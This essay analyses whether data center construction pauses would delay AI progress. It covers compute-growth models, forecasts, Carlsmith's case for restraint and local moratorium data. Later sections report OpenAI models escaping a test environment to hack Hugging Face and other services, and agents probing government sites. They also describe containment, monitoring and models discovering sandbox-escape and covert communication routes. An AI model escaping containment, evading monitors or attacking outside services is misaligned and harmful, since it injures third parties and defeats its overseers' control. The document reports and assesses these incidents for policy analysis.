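METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. If a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its "time horizon" is two hours. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

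Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

1. *Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*). The time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, *A*.
2. d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ. The speed at which methods improve depends on the compute available for experiments, *E*, and on how good the methods already are. A higher λ means that extra experiments help more. A higher β means that new ideas become harder to find as methods improve.

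The main result follows in three steps:

1. The growth rate of the time horizon equals the growth rate of training compute plus the growth rate of *A*, multiplied by a number that measures how much effective compute helps. Whitfill and colleagues estimate this number at 0.454, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long (10^0.454).
2. If compute for experiments grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. An estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95.
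3. If both uses of compute grow at the same rate *g*, the time horizon grows at 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × *g*, or about 0.89*g*.

Growth in the time horizon is therefore proportional to growth in compute. If compute doubles half as often, so does the time horizon. The second step also implies that when λ/β is near 1, the indirect route through experiments contributes almost as much to progress as training does.

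Suppose compute grows at half its usual rate for one year. At a seven-month doubling time, the time horizon goes through 12 ÷ 7, or 1.71, doublings in a normal year but only 0.86 in the slow one. The missing 0.86 doublings take six months at the normal rate, so the slow year leaves the time horizon six months behind its usual trend.

This version of the model leaves out researchers. If companies keep hiring them during the slowdown, they still find some new ideas. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving compute growth would then reduce progress by about 45 percent instead of 50. The table applies both versions to one-year slowdowns, assuming companies don't catch up afterward.

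| Reduction in compute growth for one year | Delay if only compute matters | Delay if hiring continues |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 3 months | 2.7 months |
| Half | 6 months | 5.4 months |
| All of it | 12 months | 10.8 months |

In this model, a halt delays AI for at most as long as the halt lasts, so delaying AI by several years would require a restriction that lasts at least that long.

### How good is the evidence?

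Whitfill and colleagues tested the theory on two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each company trained the small and large models in its family with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family should come mostly from compute. If the theory is right, a graph of time horizon against compute, with both on logarithmic scales, should show a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

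The points came close to that. Across 30 data points covering about a 10,000-fold range of compute, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups. The largest models fell slightly below the line. One reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which uses a large model's extra compute inefficiently. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95 percent.

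Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive. It covers only two model families, and they estimated Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks. It also tests the first equation much better than the second, because comparing models built with the same methods can't show how experiments lead to better methods.

Some flattening remained after the adjustment. If the flattening is real, a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress more, because each further step would need more compute than the last. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows after about 2028 even without a pause. In the main version of the model, AI reaches a time horizon of one week two years later than it would if compute kept growing at its earlier pace. In the version with diminishing returns, the delay is seven years.

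The seven-month doubling time is out of date. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. More recent tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) showed that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The pace at which time horizons grow is less uncertain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while some plausible errors could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

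A year at half speed loses six months of progress whatever the doubling time, but those six months represent more capability when the doubling time is shorter. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, then without the slowdown AI could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as with it. If the length doubles every 131 days, the tasks would be 2.6 times as long.

The faster pace is a bigger problem for the claim that progress is proportional to compute growth. If growth in time horizons has sped up a lot and growth in compute has not, something else must be contributing. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that progress may depend less on compute growth than forecasters thought, at least for now. It also considers two explanations that involve compute. Companies may have rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success,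 and they may be letting models compute for longer on each problem. Neither could keep growing so fast indefinitely without more chips, so a shortage of new data centers might still slow progress later.

The most important assumption is that there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems find better methods so quickly that progress accelerates without new hardware. Some researchers expect one. Whitfill and colleagues rule it out by assuming that experiments are a bottleneck that extra researchers, human or artificial, can't remove. They say that their model holds only until such a process begins. If one does, a construction pause could delay AI much less than the table suggests.

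### If compute stopped growing altogether

Methods would keep improving for a while after compute stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year, although their data are consistent with a range from 2-fold to 37-fold. If the 3.5-fold figure is right, β is 1 and compute for experiments suddenly stops growing, the second equation makes *A* rise by the same amount every year instead of by the same percentage. Methods then improve 2.25-fold in the first year, 1.56-fold in the second and 1.36-fold in the third. The total over three years is nearly fivefold, compared with 43-fold if compute had kept growing.

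The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, has a more detailed model. In spring 2026, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, used it with the assumptions of a colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, to estimate the effect of stopping all growth in compute for training and experiments. Lifland posted the results in the comments on *adam_scholl's Shortform* (2019), a running page of short posts on LessWrong.

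The model's main milestone is the "automated coder". An AI company reaches it when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| When compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

A halt in 2027 delays automated coding by about nine years, while the same halt in 2029 delays it by only one. By 2029, companies have added two more years of compute, which they keep, and are only about 14 months from automated coding.

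Lifland explained the nine-year delay roughly as follows:

1. Compute for experiments is growing two- to threefold a year, and the number of human researchers somewhat more slowly.
2. Ten times as much compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive. Even a hundredfold increase in people writing code has only about the same effect.
3. Growth in compute therefore accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort. Without it, software progress gradually slows, to perhaps half its normal pace on average over the first 12 years.
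4. Growth in training compute, which had provided about half of all progress, stops. Half of the remaining half is a quarter, so AI advances about four times more slowly.

The evidence for the second step comes from interviews and surveys of researchers, not from an experiment in which a company worked with less compute. The halts in the table are also permanent and apply to every source of new compute from the first day. A one-year pause on new permits would end, would affect compute only after a delay, and would leave several of those sources open.

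### Why newer forecasts imply a shorter delay

The 2030 date was soon outdated. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The biggest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

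Their strongest evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4 percent.

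Readers can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the estimate into a forecast, and most of them gave an arrival date for the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods draw on the same information from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

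If the forecasts are right, a new pause on permits could come too late to delay automated coding. A pause starting in January 2027 would begin to affect the supply of compute around mid-2028 at the earliest, and in April Kokotajlo thought automated coding was as likely to arrive before mid-2028 as after it. Suppose the pause would delay automated coding by six months if it had not already arrived. If there is a 50 percent chance that it has not arrived by then, the expected delay is three months. If that chance is 20 percent, the expected delay is about five weeks.

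A pause could still slow progress after coding is automated. A company with thousands of AI researchers would need compute to run them and test their ideas, so compute might become the main limit on progress. In Lifland's spring model, even unlimited coding labor could make research at most 15 times as productive. Halting compute growth in 2029 therefore tripled the model's time from automated coding to superintelligence, though it delayed automated coding by only a year.

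Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has so far found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But AI companies have been adding compute rapidly, so this evidence can't show how well AI researchers would do without more compute.

A halt would create such a shortage in 2027 or 2028 only if it stopped sites that are nearly finished. The federal moratorium bill would do that, and so would a nationwide version of Texas's freeze on grid connections. If the November forecasts are several years too early, a pause on permits would have more time to work.

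### How companies could work around a shortage of buildings

Most pauses let owners replace their chips, though the federal bill would ban upgrades. Newer chips usually do more computing for the same money and electricity. If an owner replaces a quarter of a site's chips each year, and each new chip does 2.5 times as much computing as the old one without using more power, the site's compute grows by 37.5 percent in the first year, with no new building or grid connection. The gain would vary by site because some older buildings can't cool the newest racks.

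AI companies can also shift compute from their customers to research. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses half to run AI for users and half for research. It expects to have 220 units next year, including 110 for research, but a pause stops it from adding any buildings. New chips in its old buildings still raise the total to about 137. If the company then uses 75 percent of that for research, it has 103 units for research, nearly the 110 it had planned.

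The company would lose a lot of revenue by doing this. Its users would get 34 units of compute, instead of the 50 they have now and the 110 they would have had without a pause. Compute would be scarce everywhere during a pause, so the company could have sold the units it took from users at high prices. It also couldn't keep doing this for long, because users would have only 34 units left. A short pause might therefore reduce the public's access to AI well before it slowed research.

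Epoch AI described a similar shift before any large pause began. It expected that companies could give training a larger share of their compute, and so keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two even if their total compute grew more slowly.

A construction pause would not directly affect software. Companies could still write better programs that let a model use other software, divide a job into steps, look up information and check its own work. Better tests and instructions can also make an existing model more useful without a new training run. For example, if a model solves a problem half the time and a reliable test can recognize a correct answer, two independent attempts will produce one 75 percent of the time, and three will do so 87.5 percent of the time. Extra attempts use compute, so a severe compute shortage would limit this gain too.

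New training methods take more compute to develop than they used to, but perhaps not so much that a short pause would stop them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, and estimates how much compute each took to develop. Among the innovations that took a lot of compute, the amount doubled every year. Barnett doubts that limits on compute alone would slow progress enough.

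At that rate, if an innovation needs 1 percent of a company's research compute today, a new one would need 2 percent next year and 4 percent the year after. A company whose compute had stopped growing could easily spare that much. After six years, a single innovation would need 64 percent, and the company would have to give up most other projects. Barnett's trend therefore fits the view that a long halt would slow the search for better methods much more than a one-year pause.

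Better methods also reduce the compute that other developers need to catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that as chips and methods improve, more organizations can afford to train a model of a given ability. A pause could hold back the largest new models while smaller developers continued to reproduce the abilities of existing ones. Data center construction overseas could also weaken the pause's effect on the largest models.

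### Compute growth may slow without a pause

Larger computing projects take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how the wait grows with the amount a company invests:

| What the company has to do | Approximate investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
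| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have an advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. Investors also tend to expand in stages, to see whether one project earns money before they pay for a much larger one. When each stage takes longer, they learn this later, and compute grows more slowly. If OpenAI's compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year, the company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

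This was a forecast, not a measured slowdown, and Epoch AI acknowledged that companies can sometimes build much faster. Musk's xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when similar projects typically took one to two years. The pattern is still plausible because even a company with unlimited money can't build a chip factory or a large power plant in a few months.

Long waits could weaken or strengthen the case for a pause. If compute growth is going to slow anyway, a pause would prevent less of it. Chip factories may also become a tighter limit than data centers. If companies already have enough space and power for all the chips they can get, a short pause on construction will hardly change how many they can run. But when a project takes three years, a company that loses a year will struggle to make it up.

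### Limiting AI research directly

People who want to slow AI have proposed rules that would work faster than a construction pause, because they apply to compute that is already running. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests the government could require AI companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. The group assumes the safety research would also improve capabilities about as much as another 5 percent of the compute would.

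A company that now uses half its compute for research would in effect have to reduce that to 10 percent, a fivefold cut. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, that would be like losing two years of growth. The rule would also prevent a company from responding to a pause by moving compute from its users to its researchers. Users would probably get more compute, and communities could decide separately whether they wanted new data centers.

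Another of the group's proposals would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. If AI is now causing most of the acceleration, this rule would target the cause, and its effect would grow as models improved faster. A construction pause would still let companies use each new model to develop the next.

Like the bill to ban superintelligence, these rules would be harder to enforce than a building ban. Auditors would have to stop companies from disguising research as customer use. For example, an outside firm could buy access to a company's model, use it to produce training data and sell the data back to the company. The AI Futures Project proposes banning such purchases and protecting whistleblowers. It thinks the government could, with little preparation, require companies to slow down, but that more preparation would make the rules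 more effective and less costly.

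## Would the extra time make AI safer?

Extra time would probably make AI safer if companies and governments used it well, but a construction pause would not make them do so. AI companies could keep training new models in the data centers they already have. OpenAI strengthened its security in 2026 after stopping training for short periods, but a construction pause would not stop training. A construction pause would help most with work that depends on people more than on computers, such as passing laws and negotiating treaties.

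### What the time would be for

| Work | Why it takes time | Does it need compute or the strongest models? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Researchers train models, test them and try again | Often both |
| Interpretability (finding out how a model works inside) | Each new generation of models needs fresh study | Access to the models, and some compute |
| Security | Engineers have to rebuild systems and look for holes | Increasingly, because strong models are good at finding holes |
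| Evaluation | Models outgrow the tests | Access to the strongest models |
| Laws | Legislators hold hearings, draft and vote, then agencies hire inspectors | No |
| Treaties | Governments negotiate and work out how to check on each other | Very little |

Outsiders can do only part of the evaluation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

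A halt in compute growth would increase the time available for safety work proportionally more than the compute available for it. Suppose a company starts with 100 units of compute, increases that 2.2-fold a year and builds a dangerous model after two years. Over those two years it has about 487 unit-years of compute (one unit-year is one unit running for a year). If a one-year halt comes first, the company builds the same model after three years, with a total of about 587 unit-years. Legislators get 50 percent more time, but safety researchers who always receive a tenth of the compute get only about 20 percent more compute. Doubling their share would give them 100 percent more without a halt.

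This example favors a pause because it assumes a full year's delay and ignores better methods. It also assumes that companies would not cut safety research when compute was short. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT plan when it ran short of compute in September 2026. Customers may therefore feel a shortage before safety researchers do, though this is only one case.

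### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes about slowing AI in a personal capacity. The central argument in Carlsmith is short:

1. Making each generation of AI safe takes time.
2. In some realistic scenarios, developers will be able to build the next generation before they know how to control it.
3. If they go ahead, AI could kill or disempower everyone.
4. Society should therefore have a way to slow down, even if it never needs to use it.

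Delay has drawbacks even if everyone cooperates. About 60 million people, or 0.75 percent of the world's population, die each year, and a safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Even if superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and catastrophes, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

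Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how fast the risk falls. A year's delay is worthwhile if research in that year reduces the risk from 30 percent to 28, but not if it reduces it only to 29.95 percent. Carlsmith expects at least the first few years of delay to be easily worthwhile, since researchers would solve the easiest problems first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, concluded in 2026 that a delay of more than a few years would rarely be worthwhile.

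These thresholds apply to each year that AI itself is delayed. A construction pause that delayed AI by three months would need to reduce the risk by only a quarter as much to make up for that delay, but it would also have to make up for the other drawbacks of stopping construction.

Countries may also find it easier to slow down together than they would in a prisoner's dilemma, the usual comparison. The table shows the risk of extinction in an example from Carlsmith, in which a country that races builds superintelligence before a more cautious rival.

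| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Your country races | 50% if you win | 50% |
| Your country holds back | 60% | 10% |

If the rival is racing, your country has reason to race too, because it would rather win and thinks its own AI would be slightly safer. If the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10 percent to 50 percent, so holding back is probably better. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing would be better in both cases. Cooperation in a stag hunt can last as long as each side trusts the other, but it fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger. A country that pauses construction while its rivals keep building moves toward the worst outcome in the table.

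Of the trade-offs, Carlsmith worries most about concentration of power. Within a country, a regulator can judge a company's safety evidence without building any AI, much as aviation regulators certify planes. Rival countries have no neutral regulator to do this for them. An inspector who sees enough to judge whether an American model is safe may also see methods that China wants. Governments could avoid this by merging their projects or letting one country police the rest, but either would concentrate enormous power. Restraint could also give authoritarian countries time to catch up.

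A construction pause largely avoids the inspection problem at first, because inspectors can count buildings without seeing any secrets. The problem returns when someone has to decide whether AI is safe enough for construction to resume.

### The objections of 2023, and what has happened since

In AI Impacts' early essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace complained that people who feared AI dismissed the idea of slowing it without much thought. Her first guess was that trying to slow some AI research was "probably" right. The leading companies kept training models after the 2023 open letter asked them to stop.

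By September 2026 the head of one of those companies, Dario Amodei, was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, and "make wise use of the time we gain." Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has more to gain than its rivals from a rule that keeps every company in its current position.

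Critics of the 2023 letter said that research on weak models might not apply to strong ones, and later events partly support them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). GPT-4 was much too limited to do this, so a halt in 2023 would have given researchers little chance to study the problem. The objection is weaker now because researchers can study the behavior in existing models, but it could become strong again if the next generation fails in new ways.

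Another objection is that a pause would create a compute overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods that makes capabilities jump when the pause ends. Unused chips are the bigger concern with a construction pause. Methods could build up during a halt in training, but they would build up much less during a construction pause because companies could use each improvement as they found it.

Suppose a company runs 100 units of compute and acquires chips that can provide another 120 during a one-year halt. If it switches them all on when the halt ends, its compute rises 2.2-fold at once instead of over a year. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, this increase in training compute would let AI complete tasks about 1.4 times as long (2.2^0.454). People would have less time to adjust to each improvement, even though AI would be no more capable than it would have been without the halt.

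The size of the jump after a pause depends on what the government stopped. If it stopped issuing permits, developers still have to build the data centers, so the chips come into use gradually. If it froze grid connections, finished buildings full of chips may be ready to switch on at once. Officials could reduce the jump by connecting them in stages. Chips also lose value quickly, which discourages companies from storing them.

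The last objection is that less careful developers would catch up. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. If a leading developer stops completely, a rival with a fraction *s* of its compute catches up in about 8 × log₂(1/*s*) months.

| Rival's compute, as a share of the leader's | Time to catch up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months |
| 10% | 27 months |
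| 1% | 53 months |

The rival would need longer if the pause also slowed the search for better methods, and less time if AI sped up that search. Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could control compute well enough to prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts they could do so for decades, because research on methods is much easier to hide than a data center.

Leaders would keep making progress during a construction pause, so rivals under the same pause would catch up more slowly than the table shows. But a single training run needs less compute than many people assume. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A 100 MW data center could do 10²⁶ calculations in about six weeks if each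 chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the cooling, and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The experiments behind such a model take more compute, but a careless developer could copy many of the results.

### What OpenAI's training pauses changed

OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, but smaller ones continued. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, its engineers isolated untrusted code more strictly, reduced access privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. They prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the new secure environments.

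These measures did not prevent another incident. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents that had examined government websites in unexpected ways.

The company has since made larger changes, which it describes in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*:

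- Its most advanced models now train without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.
- Staff can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt.
- OpenAI's strongest models search the training environment for weaknesses. They found ways to escape from isolated virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.
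- A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

During the pause, OpenAI also published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also says that companies can't yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in the aviation or nuclear industries.

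OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days, so useful security work doesn't always need a year. The pause is weaker evidence that stopping was necessary, because OpenAI might have made the same changes while training continued, and some of the work may have come after training resumed. OpenAI also judged its own progress. The changes were mostly to containment, which makes an escape less likely but doesn't make the model better aligned.

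A construction pause would lack most of what made OpenAI's pause useful. OpenAI stopped the risky activity itself, had a specific fault to fix, and could use its strongest models to test the repair. A ban on new data centers would let the risky training continue and would not give anyone a specific fault to fix. Its one advantage is that it would bind every company in the area it covered, whereas OpenAI stopped alone, "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

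### Limiting what AI can do

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models' abilities. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

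Pachocki suggests measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives each correct next word, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that always gives the correct word a 25 percent chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a 50 percent chance has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a score that companies agreed not to go below.

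Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. His comparison of loss with a broader index of capability shows that loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
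|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 would reach a limit on loss first because it has the lowest loss, although o1 and o3 are more capable. Kaplan also warns that companies could change their scores by altering the training data or the format of the test. The limit might push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

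The proposal has bigger problems than its choice of measure. Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would have the force of law. The table compares the three approaches.

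| Approach | What it limits | When development could go further | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction pause | New computing sites | When the pause ends | Training continues in existing sites |
| OpenAI's proposal | The capability of new models | When a company shows that its safeguards are good enough | No agreed limit, inspector or penalty |
| Superintelligence bill | AI development itself | Never for superintelligence; for other advanced AI, once a regulator has set safety rules | Officials would have to define and detect the banned work |

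Carlsmith prefers repeated checks, with a way to approve each new stage, to a single long pause. OpenAI's proposal takes this approach, as does the part of the bill that would let other advanced AI resume under safety rules, but the permanent ban does not. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that no ban would hold forever.

A construction pause could make limits on AI capability safer, but it can't replace them. If an agreement on those limits collapsed, companies would have fewer chips than they would have had without the pause, so they would take longer to turn their research into more powerful models. That would give governments more time to respond. Regulators would still need to know how companies used their existing compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how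 companies divide their compute, which would help show whether they were using any of the extra time for safety research.

The federal moratorium bill would combine the two approaches by keeping the construction ban until Congress requires officials to approve AI products before release. But a rule that applied only at release would have come too late for two recent incidents, because the OpenAI models that broke out in July were in testing and the one that reached the internet in September was a research model.

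## Would construction stop, or move elsewhere?

Local pauses have so far delayed few of the data centers that are due to open soon. They are a bigger obstacle to early-stage proposals, but companies can often find other sites. State pauses are harder to avoid, especially when they also cover on-site power plants. Under a national halt, developers could build only in other countries, and the federal bill would restrict chip exports to try to prevent that. When a project moves, the town that blocked it may avoid the noise and the demand on its water. But the move does little or nothing to help a grid that serves both places, and it barely slows AI progress.

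### Counties that acted early

In *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, Miklian (2026) matched 2,191 data center projects to 603 restrictions that local governments in 445 counties had adopted by October 2026. More than half of those counties (256) had no data center project on record, so their restrictions might deter future developers but had no known project to stop.

When officials responded to a project with restrictions, they tended to act quickly. In a typical month, about one county in 1,000 adopted its first restriction. The monthly chance of adopting one was 1.76 percentage points higher in the six months beginning with a project's announcement, but only 0.38 points higher in the next six months, an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

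To find out whether early restrictions were associated with less construction, Miklian examined the 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. For 110 of them, a local government in the county had adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement. Miklian compared how many of these projects and how many of the others had started construction by October 2026, adjusting for project size and announcement month.

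| Projects | Started construction | Adjusted difference from projects without an early restriction |
|---|---|---|
| No early restriction (788) | 370 (47%) | – |
| Early restriction (110) | 18 (16%) | 7.9 points lower |
| Early restriction, residents already organized (71) | 17 (24%) | 1.4 points lower |
| Early restriction, no recorded opposition (39) | 1 (3%) | 20.2 points lower |

The unadjusted gap of 31 points is misleading because developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so those projects had at most ten months to break ground. The adjusted gap of 7.9 points would mean about nine fewer construction starts among the 110 projects. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 16.75 points lower to 1.99 points higher, so the effect could be zero.

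Miklian expected restrictions to matter most where residents had organized first, but found the opposite. One explanation is that residents often organize after a developer applies for permits, when a moratorium on new applications is too late to stop that project. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for 180 days but continued to apply the old rules to two projects already seeking permits. Independence, Missouri, exempted a project by the cloud company Nebius that was already under review.

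Even a precisely measured gap would not show that the restrictions caused it, because a project with weak financing or no grid connection may fail whatever the council does. Developers canceled 24 of the 110 projects, ten of them before the restriction, six in the same month, and only eight afterward.

Miklian also matched projects to restrictions by county, although a city's moratorium applies only within the city. Counting projects that a restriction never covered could hide a real effect. The comparison group also combines counties that acted later with counties that never acted, so the comparison can't support Miklian's conclusion that early restrictions work better than late ones.

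Restrictions may also spread. In the three months after a county adopted one, neighboring counties where the same opposition group was active adopted their own in 5 of the 54 county-months that Miklian observed, compared with a usual rate of about one in 900. After adjustment, the estimated increase was 5.8 percentage points a month, but the interval ran from a 1.2-point decrease to a 12.7-point increase, so this result is inconclusive too. If the effect is real, a developer who leaves one county may soon face a moratorium in a neighboring one.

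### Why so little capacity faces a delay

SemiAnalysis, an infrastructure research firm, checked individual projects and found that local moratoriums had a small effect. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, the firm's October 2026 audit covered about 21 GW of planned capacity in areas with moratoriums. Only three projects, totaling about 2.3 GW, were likely to be delayed. That is 11 percent of the capacity in those areas and 6 percent of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expected to open in 2027.

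The other projects were outside the area a moratorium covered, already had the permit it blocked, or would not need that permit until the moratorium ended. However, the firm's estimate has risen since September, when it expected delays to only 1.5 GW out of roughly 20 (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*).

Miklian's gap and the SemiAnalysis figure can both be right, because Miklian counts projects while SemiAnalysis counts gigawatts and compares them with the capacity due to open soon. Suppose a region has nine proposed 50 MW data centers and one 2,000 MW campus under construction. A moratorium that stops the nine proposals blocks 90 percent of the projects but only 18 percent of the capacity, and probably none of the capacity due next year. Most of the projects that faced early restrictions in Miklian's study were less than a year old, so few of them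 could have opened in 2027 anyway.

Blocking an early proposal may not reduce total construction. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) found that most cancellations involved proposals with no equipment on order and no grid agreement. Requests for grid connections nationwide exceed 1,000 GW, far more than anyone will build. If a town blocks one of these proposals, the technology company that might have rented the building can rent another, and the country ends up with as many data centers as it would have had anyway, even though no project visibly moves.

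Investors still have reason to worry about local opposition, because a developer can lose a lot of money on a blocked site even if the industry builds the same capacity elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley, the investment bank, now considers community resistance a material risk that developers must assess as they would land, power or labor. The bank was describing how hard it has become to get a site approved.

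### The larger risk in 2028

The October audit left out the most important pause, which is in Texas. On September 21, the state froze permits from its environmental regulator, adding to the August freeze on grid connections. Barkin and colleagues call a long permit freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast. They are confident about 2027 because builders had already started on about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due that year in the 20 leading states. For 2028, they expect 62.2 GW nationwide, most of it not yet under construction. Nearly 30 percent of that (about 18 GW) would be in Texas.

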